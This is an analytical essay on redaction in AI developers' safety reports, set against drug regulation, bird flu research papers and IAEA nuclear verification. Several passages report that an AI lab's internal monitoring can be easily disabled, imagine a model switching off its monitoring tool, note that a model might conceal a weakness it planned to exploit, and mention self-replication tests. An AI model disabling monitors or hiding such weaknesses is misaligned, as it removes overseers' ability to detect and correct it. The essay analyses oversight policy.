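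Drug companies also keep much of a drug's value after its trial reports are published. Patents can stop rivals from copying the drug, and EU rules on data exclusivity normally prevent makers of generics from relying on the original company's trials for eight years and from selling their copies for ten. The European Commission has enforced these rules by revoking its approval of several generic versions of the multiple sclerosis drug Tecfidera, and in February 2026 the EU's General Court rejected three challenges to those decisions. Companies are still litigating over one extra year of protection for the drug.

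An AI developer has no comparable period of exclusivity for its safety tests or training methods. It may be able to patent some methods, but applying usually makes the method public, and a rival's use of it inside a data centre would be hard to detect. This gives AI developers a stronger case than drug companies for hiding how their tests and methods work, but it doesn't justify hiding a bad test result.

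An assessor could still adopt much of EMA's procedure by writing it into a contract with the developer before testing starts. The developer would mark the individual words it wants redacted, rather than whole pages, and explain the specific harm that publishing each passage would cause. The assessor would decide which redactions to accept. It could then publish the number it rejected and its reasons, without revealing the passages it agreed to redact. But a developer could refuse these terms and still sell its model.

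## Redaction in AI developers' safety documents

AI developers write their own safety documents and usually don't need anyone's approval for what they remove from the public versions. A drug company, by contrast, has to convince the European Medicines Agency before it can redact part of a trial report. American states have only recently begun to set rules for redaction by AI developers.

### Redaction rules in California, New York and Illinois

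California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws.

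A developer that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which would help an investigation after an accident but doesn't help current readers of the document. The act doesn't assign any official to check redactions. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A redaction that reversed the meaning of a passage might qualify, but the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect it.

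New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also exempts trade secrets from disclosure, as the legal scholar Hattingh notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. An auditor who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document could notice a bad redaction but might not be able to overrule it.

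These laws do not govern everything a developer publishes. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Under that policy, it publishes risk reports every three to six months. These are its most detailed safety documents, and they follow redaction rules that Anthropic wrote itself.

### Hattingh's argument about trade secrets

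*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, September 2025) examined draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Its argument starts from the wide range of things that can count as trade secrets, including model weights, research ideas, the knowledge that some method does not work, and the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much that last category could cover. The report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than the company's best released model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic could probably have argued that the model's existence was a trade secret, and the public would not have known to ask about it.

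Some trade secrets are also facts the public needs to judge a risk. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a new and very efficient safety test, which a rival could reconstruct from its basic idea alone. Because the secret is real, the developer could remove the whole description and still comply with the law, but readers could not then tell whether the test is any good.

Weak trade secret claims also survive because nobody tests them. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when two parties dispute it, and until then a company has a strong incentive to treat doubtful cases as secret. Drug regulators' experience suggests that companies do redact too much. When the European Medicines Agency checked the commercial redactions that companies proposed under its Policy 0070, it rejected about three-quarters of them.

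The trade secret argument for redaction is stronger for methods than for results. Hattingh wrote in 2026 that companies find it harder to claim general or abstract information as a trade secret, because it gives rivals less to copy. A developer could plausibly justify withholding how it built a filter, but it would be hard to justify withholding how often the filter failed. If the law doesn't provide for anyone to review redactions, though, the developer may never have to defend either choice.

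The drafts had some safeguards. All four required a justification for redactions but didn't specify what would count as sufficient. Outside California, state officials could but did not have to request the full text, and the bills didn't specify what they could do with it. The Illinois and Michigan drafts required yearly audits. Hattingh doubted that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims, which seems a fair doubt about any audit that isn't mainly about trade secrets.

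### Two proposed repairs

Hattingh first proposes a public-interest exception, under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety, and the law could exempt model weights outright.

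The second proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the state's attorney general, who could challenge a trade secret claim. The developer would then get a hearing and could suggest another way to disclose the information before publishing a corrected version. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge such claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

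Developers have a reasonable objection to the first proposal. If D spends a year building a better safety test and then has to publish it, its rivals get the test for nothing, and D may spend less on the next one. But the exception would apply only if D could find no other way to inform the public, and in many cases D could describe what the test measures, how often it misses a dangerous model and who checked it, without explaining how to build it. If rivals do copy the safety test, D loses an advantage, but their models may become safer.

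The first proposal would achieve little without the second, because the developer would still decide what the public needs to know. The second is also incomplete, because it lets the state contest claims of trade secrecy but not the other grounds for redaction.

A review could also be too slow. Leading developers now release new models every month or two, so a six-month review would often end after a better model had replaced the one under review. The state could follow EMA's practice and allow immediate publication with the disputed passages hidden, then require an update.

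### The Takings Clause and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

A company could challenge either repair under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to sell them, and it sued when Congress allowed the agency to disclose such data.

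The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosing them was a taking depended largely on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data it submitted before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality, or after 1978, when it knew the new rules.

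The Court left the law in force and held that Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking, though Hattingh mistakenly writes that it struck down part of the law. So a state that lost such a case might still be able to require a disclosure, but have to pay for it.

Each year that the AI laws let developers redact any trade secret may strengthen the expectation that they always can, so Hattingh wants the exception in place early. A 2002 decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives this worry some support. The court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had explicitly promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

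The danger is probably smaller than that case suggests. Frontier AI has no such tradition, and the First Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois. *Monsanto* itself suggests that a state can set stricter terms for information that companies create after the rules change. AI developers' tests and models go out of date quickly, so those terms would soon cover most of the information that matters. Some states already limit trade secrecy for safety. Pennsylvania, for example, can require disclosure of storage-tank information that bears on public health, even if it reveals a trade secret.

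### xAI's suit over training data

xAI is making the takings argument against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. Unlike SB 53, that law has no exemption for trade secrets. It also covers models released since the start of 2022, before the law existed.

xAI makes two takings claims. The more ambitious is that the state is simply appropriating its property, as if it had built a road across the company's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won with that argument over a trade secret, and doubts that the law reaches xAI's secrets at all. It asks for a "high-level summary", so xAI could state that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries, which suggests that a developer can comply without giving away anything vital.

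xAI also claims that the law interferes so much with the value of its secrets that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic harm, the law's public purpose and the company's reasonable expectations. xAI points out that it learned of the rules only a year after it began operating. Hattingh replies that states have long required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products, and that nobody could have relied on a settled tradition of keeping summaries of AI training data secret.

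xAI's best point concerns the older models. California can tell a company that disclosure is the price of selling AI in the state, but xAI cannot go back to 2022 and decline to sell. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public's needs. xAI further argues that the law is too vague and that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be harder to challenge this way, because they concern mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and because they exempt trade secrets. That exemption weakens them as disclosure laws but helps protect them in court. If xAI won its takings claims, legislators would have more reason to keep such exemptions broad.

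### Anthropic's own redaction rules

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aims to minimize redactions in its risk reports. The policy lists four reasons to redact: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, and some of the reasons are broader than those in SB 53. Intellectual property includes any "confidential business information", and legal obligations include contracts, so signing a confidentiality clause with a partner could give a company a reason to redact something.

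Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, "though in many cases this will necessarily be very high-level". It gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Those employees can object if the public version is misleading. This is a useful check, although they work for the company they would be criticizing.

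The policy also has a good test for excessive redaction. A report is "significantly redacted" if it omits something that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the conclusions. But Anthropic's own leaders and oversight bodies apply the test, and the policy requires outside review of a significantly redacted report only if the report also covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of those oversight bodies, asks for it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, calls the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

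Anthropic used a narrower rule for an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". This rule resembles Hattingh's public-interest exception, except that the company itself weighs the public benefit. In this case, an outside evaluator, METR (2026), received a version that included the five passages missing from the public one.

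### Blanks, labels, paraphrases and assurances

How much information readers lose to a redaction depends partly on what the developer puts in its place. Suppose the full version of D's report contains this sentence: "In March an internal model switched off its monitoring tool by changing one setting, and staff noticed nine days later." D could replace it in several ways.

| Replacement | What readers would see |
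|---|---|
| Blank | [Redacted] |
| Labelled gap | [One incident involving an internal model, withheld for security reasons] |
| Paraphrase | An internal model disabled a safety tool, and staff took more than a week to notice. |
| Assurance | Nothing we have withheld would change our conclusions. |

A visible redaction shows readers that something is missing and roughly where. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers cannot tell from that entry whether the missing appendix concerns a minor technical matter or a serious weakness. A visible redaction is still much better than an unmarked deletion, because readers can ask about what is missing.

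When a document labels what it has left out, usually with the reason, readers can work out which conclusions depend on the missing text. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against weapons-related misuse meet its own standard. An appendix addresses that standard's overall target and seven specific criteria, but gives no evidence for two of the seven. The details of the threat models are "internal only", and Anthropic does not share how the safeguards work in partners' computing environments "for confidentiality reasons".

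These gaps differ in importance. In the body of the document, Anthropic summarizes the threat models and explains that it expects a would-be attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, because a safeguard that only slows attackers down works less well against someone who needs just one good answer. Anthropic admits that it is uncertain about this, so readers know where the argument is weak even though they cannot examine the underlying details. For partners' environments, readers see only the label, so they cannot tell whether the same protections apply to customers who reach the model through another company.

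The opening notice of the same document lists three grounds for redaction: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The last is a poor reason on its own, because an assessor can publish a preliminary result with a warning that it may change. SB 53, which came later, does not include this ground.

A good paraphrase gives readers the finding without the sensitive detail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its system for monitoring its models' work inside the company does not cover all of their use, and that there are simple ways to disable it. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic left the specific weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and the data that future models learn from.

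Readers can also infer roughly how bad the hidden weaknesses are. rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote that none was as severe as the ones it already knew about. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, and they did not name them. That is some evidence that the weaknesses were worth keeping secret, though a model that had found one and planned to use it might not say so.

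Another paraphrase in the August report is a count. rud.is notes that Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. There are 210 ways to choose six controls from ten, so a thief learns little about where to start. Readers learn that most of the controls have some exception or limit, but not whether an exception to two-person approval, for example, would be trivial or large. Anthropic could have said how serious the worst caveat was without revealing which control it concerned.

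A paraphrase can also mislead, because its author chooses the words. D could describe its March incident as "a brief irregularity in monitoring", and readers could not tell that this was too mild. It is therefore more important to have a second person who has seen the original check a paraphrase than a blank.

Readers learn very little when a developer says that nothing withheld from a report on its own model would change the conclusions, since few companies would publish a conclusion and then announce that the hidden evidence contradicts it. The same assurance is more credible from an evaluator with a reputation for independence.

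METR left some material out of the published version of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR employee, listed the omissions on the forum LessWrong: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

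The list makes the assurance more useful, because readers can see what kinds of evidence METR is vouching for. The reasoning extracts are probably the greatest loss to other researchers, who might have interpreted them differently. An evaluator can report that its own conclusion would stay the same, but it cannot speak for readers who weigh the evidence another way. Sato also said the evaluation was not intended to be a robust formal oversight document. A regulator relying on a similar evaluation should want to see the missing text.

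### The incident that Claude read

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic redacted one incident in full, and what happened is not public. Mowshowitz places the redaction in a subsection on how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models. That placement suggests, but does not establish, that the incident involved a model working inside the company.

Readers know that the redacted incident matters because Anthropic had one of its own models review the draft. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it to look for anything the draft got wrong, left out or redacted too heavily. After a 24-minute review, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but judged the redacted incident to be among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. It argued that Anthropic could have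 published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

Claude made two other criticisms. It found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the company's risk rating. Anthropic published all of this, though not the incident, and called the criticisms fair. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

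Claude's review was a real check in one respect, because Claude could compare the draft with internal records that no outside reader had. A person would need far longer than 24 minutes to search a company's messages and code. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote the question and controlled the access, and the reviewer was its own product. Claude acknowledged the conflict: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." If Anthropic's models did have dangerous aims, a review by one of them would be least reliable on that subject.

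Claude's praise is therefore weak evidence. Its criticism is stronger because neither Anthropic nor a model protecting itself had an obvious reason to invent an important incident and complain that it was missing. A single run could still produce such a complaint by chance. If Anthropic ran the review twenty times and published the instructions and the number of runs that objected to each redaction, readers could see whether the complaint was consistent. They would still have to trust Anthropic's account of the runs, so an outside reviewer's findings would be stronger evidence.

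The criticism has already affected how at least one careful reader, Mowshowitz, judges the report. He took Anthropic's disclosures as modestly good news, provided the redacted incidents "don't change things much". Claude's verdict gives some reason to think this redacted incident might change that assessment.

Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic calls the failures it published only a "representative sample". The company's promise to disclose every redaction covers text removed from a draft. Neither that promise nor SB 53's rules on redaction cover incidents that were never included in the draft. Some omissions are innocent. Anthropic's February report left out the contractor platforms where its biological filters were not running. The company explained that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. Anthropic could publish the total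 number of failures it knows about alongside the sample, so that readers could at least see how many it had left out.

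## Withholding hazardous details

AI developers can redact their safety documents to protect public safety as well as trade secrets. The owner of a trade secret bears most of the loss from a leak and can decide to accept it, but the harm from a leaked hazardous detail falls on people who had no part in the agreement between the developer and the assessor.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is broad enough to cover both a company losing trade secrets to a competitor and an enemy becoming stronger, which he treats as separate kinds of hazard.

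D's permission doesn't make a hazardous detail safer to publish. Pooling doesn't reliably make it safer either, and can make the hazard worse. If the assessor reports that one kind of attack worked on all four models, readers can't single out a developer, but an attacker learns that they could use it against any of the four.

Some details are hazardous only temporarily. Once D repairs its filter, the old attack no longer works on the model D runs on its own servers. But the AI Security Institute points out that developers cannot patch an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download the weights and run the old version. An assessor can therefore set a release date for some details, but only if it knows that a repair will reach every copy.

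### What a finding can reveal

A report on the four developers could reveal four different things to an attacker:

| What readers learn | Example |
|---|---|
| That something is possible | Testers got past the safeguards of every model. |
| Which system is weakest | D's model was the easiest to attack. |
| Which step is the bottleneck | Most attempts failed at the third of six stages. |
| How it is done | The exact wording of the attack |

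If the conclusion is that an attack is possible, the assessor can't publish it without revealing that fact. Bostrom calls this kind of information an idea hazard and contrasts it with a data hazard, such as a blueprint. Other countries learned from the first nuclear explosion that a bomb would work, though they still had to design one. A group that thinks an attack has a one-in-ten chance of success may not spend six months on it, but it might after reading that testers managed it in a week.

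Almost any comparison also tells attackers that a weak system exists, and leaving out D's name will only briefly delay them in finding it. Bostrom describes a related attention hazard, in which pointing to one option among many saves an adversary the search, even if the option was already public. The AI Security Institute created a mild attention hazard when it reported that jailbreaks are often much easier to find for harmful requests outside biology. Publishing this was probably right, because legislators and developers need to know that protection is uneven.

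An assessor can usually leave out a hazardous method without changing the conclusion. Deciding whether to name the bottleneck is harder, because both attackers and defenders can use it to decide where to concentrate. When the institute tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, it reported that the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to keep lasting access to the new machines. Publishing that seems safe enough, since the obstacle is the models' own lack of skill. In a report on weapons, a team trying to build one could learn from the equivalent sentence which specialist to recruit.

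A redaction can attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. If an assessor lists eight methods of attack and blacks out the details of one, readers will assume it is the one that works. Leaving out the same kind of detail for all eight would be safer.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous finding without its methods concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of 615 confirmed patients, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2013). In 2011 two research groups with US government funding produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted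 its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice on experiments with H5N1 avian influenza. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted people to know that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, because nobody had been sure of this before and governments could now prepare for it. The board's statements appear in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

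The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. NIH (2012), the US agency that had funded the work, welcomed the researchers' decision in January to suspend such experiments for 60 days. The pause eventually lasted a year.

The plan was to withhold the methods from publication but still share them with people who had a legitimate need. Laboratories that track flu, for example, needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government began looking for a secure system for sharing them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They discussed who would qualify for access, who would run the system, how it would send out the information and whether recipients could keep it confidential. They concluded that nobody could set one up quickly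 enough and that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Some also pointed out that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing.

Restricting access also faced legal obstacles. Countries share flu samples under an international framework that promises them some of the benefits, and some might have become less willing to share samples if the United States restricted the results. American export rules exempt research that scientists ordinarily publish, but Gottron and Shea explain that a project loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A scientist might then need a licence to share the work with a foreign colleague in the same building. The US health department eventually gave up on restricted access for these papers.

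In late March the board met again and reversed its advice. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, could help with surveillance and would support international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of it soon.

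*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) announced that the government agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

The board had several reasons to change its mind, so the case doesn't prove that partial publication never works. The authors had revised and clarified their papers, and board members had seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified briefing. Gottron and Shea note that the board did not say how much each factor mattered. The public therefore had to take the decision to publish partly on trust, as it had with the earlier decision to withhold.

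NIH did not know that the results were potentially dangerous until the researchers had submitted their papers, which left only months to design a system that needed international agreement. It later reviewed 785 projects involving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and classed ten as research of particular concern. AI assessors can usually tell before they begin which tests might produce hazardous details, so they have time to decide who will receive those details.

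Both sides of the board still wanted a permanent way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The editors of *Science* favoured an international system for readers with a "need to know", but the editors of *Nature* ruled out redacting key details or restricting access to them in future.

### Test details that the AI Security Institute withholds

In its trends report, the AI Security Institute gives scores for chemistry and biology but withholds details of high-risk tasks and some of its methods for testing them. One chart shows how well models give laboratory advice based on photographs in three tasks. The institute anonymized the tasks, so readers see only that human experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on them.

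The institute often reports models' scores relative to experts' scores, which lets readers understand a result without seeing the questions. It has two private sets of more than 280 questions each. Experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The best models beat the biology experts' score by up to 60%, for a score of about 61%.

That comparison depends heavily on the choice of experts. The institute used people with doctorates or "equivalent professionals", a group that could include someone with four years' experience in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know less about laboratory work than a practising biologist. If a stronger panel had scored 50%, the same model would have been only about 22% better. Outside scientists can't test this by giving the questions to another panel. The upward trend is more reliable because the institute compares every model with the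 same baseline, but with a stronger panel, models would have overtaken experts later.

Outsiders also can't check the grading. An AI grader scores written laboratory procedures from 1 to 10, and any procedure that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. The institute confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the procedures were feasible. But a biologist who cannot read the others can't tell whether the grader missed an error that would ruin the experiment, or whether the tasks resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon. The institute acknowledges that it is still working on how to validate its AI graders.

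The institute also found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for one kind of virus work, compared with people using only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers still have to trust the institute's judgement of what was feasible.

The report links to general accounts of how the institute builds these tests. It could also include a few made-up questions, as the Canadian guide for evaluators suggests, along with models' real answers and the marks those answers received. Biologists could then judge the marking without learning anything about the dangerous tasks.

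### The mosaic problem

Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can reveal something hazardous when combined, which is known as the mosaic problem. Bostrom notes that people designing biological weapons would draw on work in virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. Similarly, if the bird flu papers had been redacted, some scientists could have filled the gaps using methods they already knew.

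The anonymized laboratory tasks show how this could happen with AI tests. Suppose an assessor publishes a chart in which models do very well on an unnamed task where experts scored 64%. A year later, a colleague publishes a paper on choosing human experts and reports that they scored 64% on a named procedure, without mentioning AI. A reader who has both documents can infer which dangerous procedure the models are good at. A reviewer who checked only one of them would have found nothing wrong.

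Checking every combination of documents is impractical. Twenty documents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and other organizations keep publishing more. It is easier for the assessor to keep a confidential list of the facts it needs to protect, record which clues to each are already public, and check every new document against that list. Someone has to maintain the list across teams and years, because the person who approved one document may have left before a related one appears.

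The mosaic argument is also easy to abuse, because almost any fact could combine with some other fact to cause harm. A reviewer who wants to withhold a passage on these grounds should have to identify the other facts and explain, at least to a colleague with access, what a reader could infer by combining them with the passage.

### The case for publishing more

Defenders often need the same details as attackers. The WHO group preferred full disclosure because the bird flu data could help laboratories detect dangerous strains early and might help with vaccines. If an attack works on D's model, A, B and C need to test their own models against it, as do smaller companies and university researchers. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that the institute shares its findings on chemical and biological risks directly with leading AI companies,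 British officials and allied governments. A small developer that doesn't receive such findings may have to discover the same weakness itself.

However, a detail helps defenders only if they can act on it. The minority made this point about flu surveillance, and it applies even more strongly to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. A company can use a published attack to repair its own hosted model within days, but people who downloaded an unprotected model don't have to replace it.

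Secrecy can also hide poor work, because an assessor can withhold a badly designed test by claiming that it is dangerous to publish. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see publication as dangerous. The people who wrote a test should therefore not be the only ones to decide which parts are hazardous.

Finally, AI models may be able to supply details that an assessor withholds. Developers of biological AI tools sometimes publish only part of how a tool works, to protect its commercial value or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited descriptions, and measured how well the rebuilt tools worked on new data. The agents had training data, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and no internet access.

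The agents substantially reproduced some tools but had limited success with a highly complex one. Moderate evidence suggested that they remembered some of the tools from training, so part of their success may not carry over to methods that were never public. They also received training data, which a real developer could withhold. The study therefore casts more doubt on the value of withholding only the method than on withholding both the method and the data.

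The same problem affects the AI Security Institute's own tests. The institute reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than experts at solving laboratory problems. A model that does this well on a secret test may also be able to tell users much of what the institute withheld, if they can get past the model's safeguards. The institute has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Withholding details is therefore least effective for the models reported to be most dangerous, though it still hinders people who lack the skill to break the safeguards.

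Before publication, an assessor can test whether a redaction works by giving the redacted page to a capable model on a sealed system and asking it to restore the missing passage. If the model does so easily, the assessor should look for clues in the surrounding text and consider removing them too. If the model can still restore the passage without those clues, the redaction mainly hinders readers who want to check the work.

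## Public conclusions from confidential data at the IAEA and the OPCW

Two international bodies have long published conclusions based on evidence that includes trade secrets, hazardous details and information given in confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones.

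The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The agency's standard agreement with members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is stricter. It bars the agency from publishing or passing on what it learns in carrying out the agreement, with two main exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors, and it may publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board and the countries concerned agree.

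The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex lets the OPCW publish general information about how the Convention is working, in line with its members' decisions, and anything else that the country concerned agrees to release. Countries accepted the IAEA's and the OPCW's rules before the first inspection, so neither body has to negotiate the basic terms after a bad result.

### From inspections to the Safeguards Statement

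Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations and checks. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals. These pooled totals indicate how much work the agency did, but not what it found.

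For each part of a plant that handles nuclear material, the basic calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends the year with 519 kg. One kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurement error could easily explain that gap if the combined standard error is 2 kg, but if it is 0.1 kg, the gap needs another explanation. The IAEA reports such results, with their limits of accuracy, to the country but not to the public.

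Analysts combine the results with satellite images, trade records and other information to reach a conclusion about each country. Every June the Board discusses the Safeguards Implementation Report for the previous year and decides what to publish. Japan supported the "partial release as proposed" of the report for 2025 in a speech by its Permanent Mission in Vienna (*IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*). The published part contains the Safeguards Statement, which gives the conclusions, and some background. The full report, which has more about how inspections went and what problems arose, goes only to governments. In its speech, Japan mentioned "delay or omission of reporting" by some countries but didn't name them.

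For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards:

| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion |
|---|---:|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
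| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer by a recognized nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
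| Outdated protocol for small quantities | 15 | None |

Three more members of the treaty had no comprehensive agreement in force, so the agency drew no conclusion about them either. In the report for 2025, the first group again had 75 states and the second had grown to 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). One state could have joined the first group and another left it without changing the total.

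### "All" and "declared"

The IAEA's strongest conclusion about a country differs from the next strongest by one word, "all". The agency can use that word only if it has found no sign that the country diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. The country must also have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

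The IAEA can truthfully reach the weaker conclusion, which covers only declared material, about a country with a secret weapons programme. Iraq had such a programme in the 1980s while inspectors kept finding its declared material in order, and the additional protocol was largely a response to the failure to detect it.

Iran is a more recent example. It has a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force, and far too many facilities for a small quantities protocol, so it must have been one of the 31 states whose declared material the IAEA judged peaceful in 2024. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The two findings are compatible because the first covered only declared material, but a reader who saw only that one would have had a much too favourable impression.

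The agency has found no particular wrongdoing in the 15 states with no conclusion. They have little or no nuclear material, and an old version of their protocol limits what inspectors can learn. The Board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness, and the agency no longer draws conclusions from it. AI assessors could copy this good practice. Saying that they could not reach a conclusion would reveal no secrets, and it would be much better than giving reassurance that the evidence can't support.

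The standard sentences also group together countries in very different situations. The European Union notes that the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented it from verifying some material. The agency found no signs of a proliferation concern there. In a table, Ukraine would look the same as a country that adopted an additional protocol last year and is still working through the process.

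The conclusions are threshold verdicts, published without error bars. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can account for it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such plants use cameras, seals and frequent visits to compensate for this uncertainty, but the IAEA's public conclusion is worded the same way for a country with such a plant as for one with a single research reactor.

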